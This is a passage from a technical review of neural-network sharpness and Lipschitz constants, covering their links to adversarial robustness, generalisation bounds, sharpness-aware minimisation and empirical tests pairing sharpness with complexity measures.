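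The correlation of 0.85 is weaker evidence about attacks than it seems, because it involves robust loss rather than robust error. Assigning equal probability to ten classes gives a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.3, and many of the networks had a robust loss above that. Stutz and colleagues note that lowering the loss in this range mostly makes wrong predictions less confident and corrects few of them. Confidence probably also affects how quickly the loss rises when the weights change, so it may account for part of the correlation.

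### Training for flatness as a defence

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is the best-known method for finding flat minima. At each step it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and updates the original weights with it. MacDonald and colleagues found that SAM lowered both λmax and the Jacobian norm of ResNet18, which should make attacks harder if the margins don't also shrink. Walter and colleagues cite experiments by Wei and colleagues in which SAM improved robustness without any adversarial examples in training. Their own scaling experiment gives a reason to check such results. If a flatter network resists direct attacks, researchers should also test it on adversarial images made for other networks, in case the direct attacks failed only because the gradients had vanished.

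Adversarial weight perturbation combines the idea behind SAM with adversarial training by changing the weights to raise the loss on altered images. In the table, it lowers the final robust error from 62.8% to 54.3%. Stopping ordinary adversarial training early gives nearly the same error, 54.6%. Stutz and colleagues found that early stopping also leads to flatter minima, so flatness may improve robustness, but the result is equally consistent with flatness being a by-product of less overfitting.

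When every method uses early stopping, seeking flatness gives almost no advantage. Adversarial weight perturbation has a robust error one percentage point lower than ordinary adversarial training, while the error for Entropy-SGD is 2.3 points higher. Weight averaging, which uses a running average of the weights from many training steps, does best of the three, with a robust error of 53.0%. It beats ordinary adversarial training by 16 images out of 1,000, which could be due to chance.

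## What the two measures say about generalisation

A network generalises well if its generalisation gap, which is test loss minus training loss, is small. Theorems connect both kinds of sensitivity to this gap, but the bounds they give are far too large to be informative for practical networks. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments that train many networks and check whether those with higher sensitivity have larger gaps.

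### A margin bound with a product of spectral norms

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved the best-known link between Lipschitz constants and generalisation. Take a ReLU network, n training examples and any margin γ > 0. Leaving out logarithmic factors and a small term for chance, the theorem states that with high probability

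test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + B P R / (γ√n).

The test error is the share of new examples that the network misclassifies, and the margin is the correct logit minus the highest other logit. B is the root-mean-square length of the inputs, and P is the product of the layers' spectral norms. R is a correction that depends on how far the weights are from reference matrices Mᵢ chosen before training, such as the starting weights:

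R = (Σ (sᵢ / ‖Wᵢ‖₂)^(2/3))^(3/2),

where sᵢ is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows of Wᵢ − Mᵢ.

The proof counts how many clearly different functions the layers can produce. A small change in an early layer can grow by a factor of up to the product of the later layers' norms, so larger norms allow more distinct functions and so more chances to fit the training examples by accident. Multiplying all logits by ten raises both P and the margins tenfold but leaves the generalisation bound unchanged, because only the ratio of margin to Lipschitz bound matters, as with certified radii.

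An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is vacuous. Suppose P is 10⁴³, roughly the product bound of a trained ResNet50. Even with B = R = 1 and a margin of 10, the last term falls below 1 only with more than 10⁸⁴ training examples, whereas ImageNet has about 10⁶.

Small networks can have this problem too. With P = 27, inputs of length 9, a margin of 10 and 60,000 examples, BP/(γ√n) is about 0.1. But if sᵢ is 20 times the spectral norm in each of three layers, R is 104 and the bound is about 10.

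### Could a vacuous bound still rank networks?

A bound that was too large by the same factor of 10³⁰ for every network would still rank them perfectly. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020) makes this point about vacuous measures in general. It describes a contest to predict the generalisation gap, in which entrants had to find a measure that ranks trained networks by their gap. One set of networks had 9 or 12 convolutional layers and also varied in width, dropout, weight decay and batch size.

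The product of spectral norms is at a disadvantage when used to rank networks by generalisation, because it overstates sensitivity more for some networks than for others. If it overstates sensitivity by a factor of 2 per layer, three extra layers multiply the overstatement by 8, regardless of how the network performs on new data. Rescaling single neurons can also change the product without changing the function the network computes, which can reverse a ranking.

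Some other norm-based measures do not consistently track the effect of width on generalisation. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) trained two-layer networks of different widths on MNIST. A network with 32 hidden neurons could fit the training data, but wider networks generalised better. The measures they computed fell as the width rose to 128, consistent with this improvement. Beyond 128, a measure based on the squared weights and another based on products of weights along each path from input to output both rose.

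### Two arguments for flat minima

The informal case for flat minima goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) summarises it in terms of precision. If the loss near a minimum is ½λw², keeping the loss within ε of its minimum requires an error in w of at most √(2ε/λ). Raising λ a hundredfold means storing w ten times more precisely, which takes 3.3 more bits. According to the minimum description length principle, models that need fewer bits generalise better.

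We can also picture the test loss as a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. A shift of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 if λ = 1 and by 0.5 if λ = 100.

Both arguments assume that the scale of the weights is fixed. In the two-weight network, going from (1, 1) to (1000, 0.001) increases the absolute precision needed for b by a factor of a thousand and reduces it for a by the same factor. The number of significant digits needed for each weight stays the same, although λmax is 500,000 times larger.

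PAC-Bayes theory gives a rigorous version that includes the size of the weights. It bounds the test loss of a network with random weights, for example Gaussian ones with standard deviation σ centred on the trained weights w. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, show how sharpness enters. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

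test loss ≤ average training loss under the noise + √((K + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

K measures how far the distribution of the weights is from one chosen before training. If that earlier distribution is a Gaussian centred on zero with the same σ, then K = ‖w‖²/(2σ²). For small σ, the average training loss under the noise is about ℓ(w) + ½σ²T, where T is the trace of the Hessian.

Suppose n = 50,000, ‖w‖² = 1,000 and the training loss is zero. In a network with T = 10, noise of σ = 0.1 raises the loss by 0.05. The square-root term is about 0.71, so the bound is about 0.76. In a network with T = 1,000, noise of only σ = 0.01 raises the loss by the same amount. K is then 100 times larger, and the bound is about 7.

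Flatness helps in this bound because it permits more noise, but a large weight norm can cancel the benefit. The curvature term is the trace of the Hessian, and a low λmax guarantees a low trace only if few directions are curved.

### Lipschitz constants as networks get wider

As a network gets wider, its test loss often falls, rises to a peak and falls again, a pattern called double descent. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, where the network has just enough weights to fit every training example. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100 until convergence. The product bound, the largest sampled Jacobian norm and the average Jacobian norm all rose up to the threshold and fell beyond it, together with the test loss.

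In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Network Functions*, an earlier version of the paper, Khromov and Singh (2023) trained 16 networks with one hidden layer and no biases on 4,000 examples with 40 inputs and 10 classes. The test loss and the Lipschitz bounds peaked at a width of 80, where the network has 40 × 80 + 80 × 10 = 4,000 weights, the same as the number of training examples.

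The peak matched the threshold less closely in other settings. With squared loss, the theoretical threshold is one weight per example per output, or a width of 800, but the peak came near 256. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the number of weights passes the number of examples between widths 11 and 12, and the peak was at 10.

The usual explanation is that a network at the threshold can fit all the examples in very few ways, so its function has to bend sharply between them. Training a wider network tends to find a smoother fit because there are many to choose from. The product bound could follow the test loss here because depth stayed fixed, so its looseness probably changed less than it would between architectures.

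Khromov and Singh also give a partial theoretical link. Train the same network from many random starts, and let f̄ be the average of the resulting functions f. At any input x,

f(x) − f̄(x) = [f(x) − f(0)] − [f̄(x) − f̄(0)] + [f(0) − f̄(0)].

The first two brackets are at most ‖x‖ times the Lipschitz constants of f and f̄. Squaring and averaging bounds the variance between runs by

3(C̄² + C²) × (mean of ‖x‖²) + a constant,

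where C̄ is the Lipschitz constant of f̄ and C is a typical constant of a single run. This variance is one part of the test loss. The calculated bounds followed its trend with width but were orders of magnitude larger. Because the result is only an upper bound, a large Lipschitz constant doesn't have to mean a large variance.

### When a lower Lipschitz constant doesn't mean better generalisation

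In other comparisons the Lipschitz constant moves the opposite way. It rises as the network learns. For the one-hidden-layer networks, the lower bound grew 63-fold at a width of 256 and 40-fold at a width of 65,536. Khromov and Singh report that adding correctly labelled training examples also raised it, although more clean data normally improves performance on new data.

Khromov and Singh trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 100% of the labels shuffled. As the share of shuffled labels grew, the Lipschitz lower bound first rose, because the network had to fit contradictory examples, and then fell once the network could no longer memorise them. With pure noise, the best prediction is the same for every input. A network that makes this constant prediction has learned nothing, but its Lipschitz constant is 0 and its generalisation gap is close to zero.

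Very wide networks fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones did, but they still couldn't generalise, because random labels on new data are unpredictable. The Lipschitz constant is useful for comparing networks that fit the same data equally well, but much less so when the data or the quality of the fit differs.

### The law of robustness and bounds that don't grow with width

Bubeck and Sellke's 2021 result that a smooth fit needs many weights is known as the law of robustness. It concerns n noisy examples with d-dimensional inputs, scaled to a length of about 1. Under technical conditions on the data and the size of the weights, almost any network with p weights that fits the examples more closely than the noise level allows has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

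√(nd/p).

Ignoring constant factors, a network with 60,000 weights trained on 60,000 examples with 784 inputs each, as in MNIST, has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 28. A Lipschitz constant near 1 requires about 47 million weights. The fall in the Lipschitz bounds beyond the interpolation threshold is consistent with this law, but the law only limits how smooth a network can be. It doesn't guarantee that training finds the smooth solution, or that a smooth solution predicts new labels correctly.

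Other theorems bound the constant from above as width grows. *Width Independent Bounds for the Local Lipschitz Constant of Deep Neural Networks*, presented at ICML 2026, proves that the local Lipschitz constant of networks with smooth activation functions doesn't increase with width, either at random initialisation or throughout lazy training. In lazy training, the network is so wide that its weights hardly move, and it behaves almost like a linear function of them.

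Earlier results were weaker. Geuchen and colleagues describe a bound from the lazy-training literature that does not depend on width, apart from logarithmic factors, once the layers are wider than the input. However, the bound covers only the layers before the last, and it doubles with each hidden layer, so ten hidden layers multiply it by 1,024. Dirksen and colleagues leave trained ReLU networks to future work.

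These theorems explain why extra width needn't make a network more sensitive. They don't explain why test loss improves, since a bound that doesn't grow with width still allows the Lipschitz constant to stay the same. Practical training may also not be lazy. Khromov and Singh concluded from the 40-fold growth at a width of 65,536 that even a network this wide moves far from its starting point.

### Large batches and sharp minima

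Keskar and colleagues revived interest in flat minima with an experiment comparing batch sizes. They trained each of six networks five times with batches of 256 examples and five times with batches containing 10% of the training set. Their measure of sharpness is the largest percentage rise in 1 + loss when each weight w can move by up to 0.001(|w| + 1). For small changes in the weights, this measure is related to λmax but not equal to it.

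| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batches | Test accuracy, large batches | Sharpness, small batches | Sharpness, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
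| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

Large batches gave minima 9 to 220 times sharper than small batches did, and always lowered test accuracy. The loss rose steeply in only about 5% of directions and stayed relatively flat in the others. Keskar and colleagues suggest that the noise in small batches pushes the weights out of sharp minima.

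The increase in sharpness is a poor predictor of how much accuracy is lost. On MNIST, sharpness rose by a factor of about 170 and accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, the shallow network's sharpness rose by a factor of 9 and its accuracy fell by 3 points. Batch size may also affect sharpness and accuracy separately. In the same paper, data augmentation and two other remedies narrowed the accuracy gap for large batches, but the minima stayed relatively sharp.

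Later studies varied more than the batch size. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained over 10,000 convolutional networks and compared more than 40 measures. Two of these measures combined sharpness with the size of the weights. Cheng and colleagues report that the two measures scored 0.360 and 0.398 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. The higher score corresponds to ordering about 70% of pairs of networks correctly. Removing the weight norm from the formulas made little difference.

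Kaur, Cohen and Lipton tested how λmax relates to generalisation in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (2023). Raising the batch size and learning rate together changed λmax but not test accuracy. Very strong dropout lowered λmax but harmed generalisation, while batch normalisation improved generalisation without consistently lowering λmax.

*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) cites a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues that found no strong correlation between scale-adjusted sharpness and test accuracy across a range of modern networks. Wen and colleagues attribute this mainly to sharp networks that generalise well, which leaves open the weaker claim that the flattest networks always generalise.

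### Flattest networks that fail on new data

Wen and colleagues disprove the weaker claim with a simple task. The input x is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They use squared error as the loss and measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian.

Consider a two-layer ReLU network with biases in its first layer. It can memorise the training set by using one neuron per example:

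f(x) = Σ yᵢ ReLU(xᵢ·x − d + 1).

The dot product is d when x = xᵢ, so neuron i outputs 1. Every other input differs from xᵢ in at least one entry, so the dot product is at most d − 2 and the neuron outputs 0. The network is right on all training examples and outputs 0 everywhere else. With d = 30 and 100 examples, it fails on all but 100 of about a billion inputs.

After a suitable rescaling of its neurons, no network that fits the examples is flatter. With the loss ½(f(x) − y)², the trace at an exact fit is the average squared length of the weight gradient. If active neuron j has value hⱼ and output weight vⱼ, this squared length is

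Σ (hⱼ² + (d + 1)vⱼ²) ≥ 2√(d + 1) Σ |vⱼ|hⱼ ≥ 2√(d + 1),

because the output has size 1 at every training example. For d = 30 the minimum is 11.1. The memorising network reaches it when hⱼ = √(d + 1)|vⱼ|.

A network with four neurons also reaches it, and is right on every input:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) − ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The trace can't distinguish these two networks, and λmax is lower for the memorising network, which generalises worse. In that network each example has its own neuron, so the 100 gradients are orthogonal and λmax is 11.1/100 = 0.11. In the four-neuron network many examples share a neuron, so their gradients overlap and λmax is at least 1.5.

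Small changes to the architecture can change whether low sharpness goes with good generalisation. Wen and colleagues compared four kinds of two-layer network, using simplified normalisation layers that don't subtract the mean. They trained the networks with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) on batches of one example.

| Architecture | Do all the flattest networks generalise? | Did networks trained with SAM generalise? |
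|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, for suitably complete training sets | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

Without biases, roughly d log d examples are enough for all of the flattest networks to generalise on this task. The last row shows that SAM can find a solution that generalises even when equally flat solutions that don't generalise exist, so something other than flatness must determine which one it finds.

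### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret and colleagues introduced SAM in 2020 to lower the largest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights θ. If g is the loss gradient at θ, the loss is highest, to first order, at

θ + ρg/‖g‖,

where it is about ℓ(θ) + ρ‖g‖. Because SAM updates θ with the gradient from this shifted point, each step needs two backward passes instead of one.

A Taylor expansion shows how curvature enters. The gradient at the shifted point is approximately

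g + ρHg/‖g‖.

The second term is ρ times the gradient of ‖g‖, so SAM favours weights where the loss gradient has a small norm. This term depends on the curvature along g. If g has no component along the top eigenvector, neither does Hg, and λmax doesn't affect the step at this order. Theory cited by Wen and colleagues shows that SAM favours a small Hessian trace when each batch has one example and both ρ and the learning rate are small.

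SAM can improve accuracy considerably. Zhong, Milsom and Murray (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*, trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs. Adding SAM to AdamW raised validation accuracy from 74.3% to 79.2% and lowered training accuracy from 92.4% to 91.0%. For ResNet50 with SGD, the gain was only 0.6 percentage points. These comparisons used equal numbers of epochs, so the SAM runs took more computation.

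Zhong and colleagues also tried a version that limits the spectral norm of the weight change in each layer, instead of the Euclidean length of the whole change. Combined with the Muon optimiser, it gave the best results on both architectures, 80.2% and 78.6%.

Their measurements on CIFAR-100 show why such gains aren't evidence that low sharpness causes good generalisation. As they increased ρ, the networks generally became flatter, and the gap between training and validation accuracy shrank. When ρ was too large, validation accuracy fell because the networks no longer fitted the training data well enough. When the accuracy gaps were equal, the spectral version almost always found sharper minima than the Euclidean one, even by the spectral measure it was designed to reduce.

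Besides lowering λmax, SAM at large ρ made the weights, gradients and internal features use fewer independent directions. Kaur and colleagues found that SAM lowered λmax at every batch size they tried, but the gain in generalisation disappeared at large batch sizes.

Cheng and colleagues distinguish between a quantity that helps when training penalises it and one that explains differences between trained networks. Weight decay penalises ‖w‖² and often improves test performance, but ‖w‖² isn't a reliable measure of generalisation because rescaling a ReLU network can change it without changing any predictions. Likewise, if penalising λmax during training improves test performance, that doesn't establish that λmax is a good measure of generalisation.

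### Testing sharpness and complexity together

PAC-Bayes theory suggests that neither sharpness nor complexity alone is enough to explain generalisation. Cheng and colleagues therefore tested each sharpness measure alongside a complexity measure, without combining the two in a formula. They used four measures of sharpness, all adjusted for the scale of the weights: λmax, the trace, and a finite-scale version of each. To compute the finite-scale trace, they added Gaussian noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of σ times the weight's size, where σ = 0.5, and divided the average rise in loss by σ².

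The four measures of complexity were

- the Euclidean norm of all the weights;
- the path norm, computed from products of weights along every path from input to output;
- the product of the layers' spectral norms;
- the function norm, which is the overall size of the logits on a fixed set of inputs, after subtracting each input's average logit.

The path norm and the spectral product were adjusted for depth by taking a root. Rescaling the weights, or changing them in any other way that preserves the function, doesn't change the function norm.

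The test uses only pairs of trained networks in which one network has both lower sharpness and lower complexity than the other. That network should have the smaller generalisation gap. The contradiction rate is the share of these pairs in which it doesn't.

| Network | Sharpness | Complexity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0.1 |

In this invented example, A should have a smaller generalisation gap than both B and C. Its gap is smaller than B's but not C's, so the contradiction rate is 50%, the same as guessing. The comparison between B and C is excluded because B is flatter but C is less complex.

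For each architecture, Cheng and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum. They kept only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, which left 24 to 58 per setting. The table gives contradiction rates for four of the sixteen pairs of measures. Training used SGD except where noted, and BN stands for batch normalisation.

| Networks | λmax and spectral product | λmax and function norm | Finite-scale trace and spectral product | Finite-scale trace and function norm |
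|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 55.3% | 2.6% | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 54.1% | 8.4% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| ResNet18 without BN, CIFAR-10 | 74.0% | 3.9% | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| VGG13 without BN, CIFAR-10 | 72.2% | 5.8% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 43.9% | 2.9% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| WideResNet without BN, CIFAR-100 | 57.4% | 31.1% | 38.5% | 31.3% |
| Vision transformer (AdamW), CIFAR-100 | – | 26.2% | – | 9.4% |
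| Vision transformer without layer normalisation (AdamW), CIFAR-100 | – | 16.5% | – | 12.8% |
| Pooled: the four CIFAR-10 settings | 64.5% | 4.1% | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| Pooled: the same four, with SGD and AdamW | 47.2% | 11.6% | 19.6% | 6.6% |
| Pooled: the three settings with BN, both datasets | 47.5% | 2.2% | 14.8% | 3.0% |
| Pooled: all six SGD settings, both datasets | 53.0% | 2.9% | 32.7% | 2.7% |

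λmax and the product of spectral norms, the two quantities closest to the subject of most published reports, predict the generalisation gap about as well as guessing, or worse. For ResNet18, a linear formula in these two explains 5% of the variation in the gap, compared with 95% for the finite-scale trace and function norm. λmax alone is no better. In six of the eight single settings, the network with the lower λmax had the larger gap more than half the time.

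The size of the weight change matters more than the choice between trace and top eigenvalue. For VGG13 without batch normalisation, when each measure was paired with the weight norm, λmax had a contradiction rate of 59.0% and its finite-scale version had a rate of 5.6%. Stutz and colleagues also got their best results with large random perturbations when they related flatness to robust loss.

The choice of complexity measure matters most when networks differ in architecture. The weight norm, paired with the finite-scale trace, had a contradiction rate of 3.0% for ResNet18 alone but 29.9% for the four CIFAR-10 settings pooled. The function norm's rate stayed at 2.1%.

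Part of the improvement from using two measures comes from leaving out the pairs on which they disagree. For ResNet18, the finite-scale trace alone is wrong for 13.3% of all pairs and the function norm alone for 25.7%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 5% of the pairs where they agree. The actual rate is 1.5%, so the two measures do complement each other, but a fair comparison with a single measure has to account for the omitted pairs.

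The pairs also fail in some settings. For WideResNet without BN, the best of the sixteen pairs had a contradiction rate of 27.7%, hardly better than the 29.1% of the function norm alone. For the vision transformer with layer normalisation, the function norm alone had a rate of 12.0%, and adding λmax raised it to 26.2%. With AdamW on CIFAR-10, the pair of λmax and the function norm had rates of 17% to 46%, while the pair of the finite-scale trace and the function norm stayed below 7%.

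The study measures the generalisation gap in cross-entropy loss rather than accuracy, which may favour the function norm. Suppose a network has almost no training loss and misclassifies 5% of test images, each by a logit margin of 5. These mistakes add about 0.25 to its test loss. Doubling all logits doubles the function norm and raises this contribution to about 0.5, without changing any predicted class.

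Confidence may also explain why λmax alone predicts generalisation so poorly. Among networks that fit the training data almost perfectly, more confident ones tend to have lower curvature, but their mistakes on new data add more to the loss. Repeating the comparison with the gap in accuracy rather than loss would show how much of the function norm's success depends on confidence.
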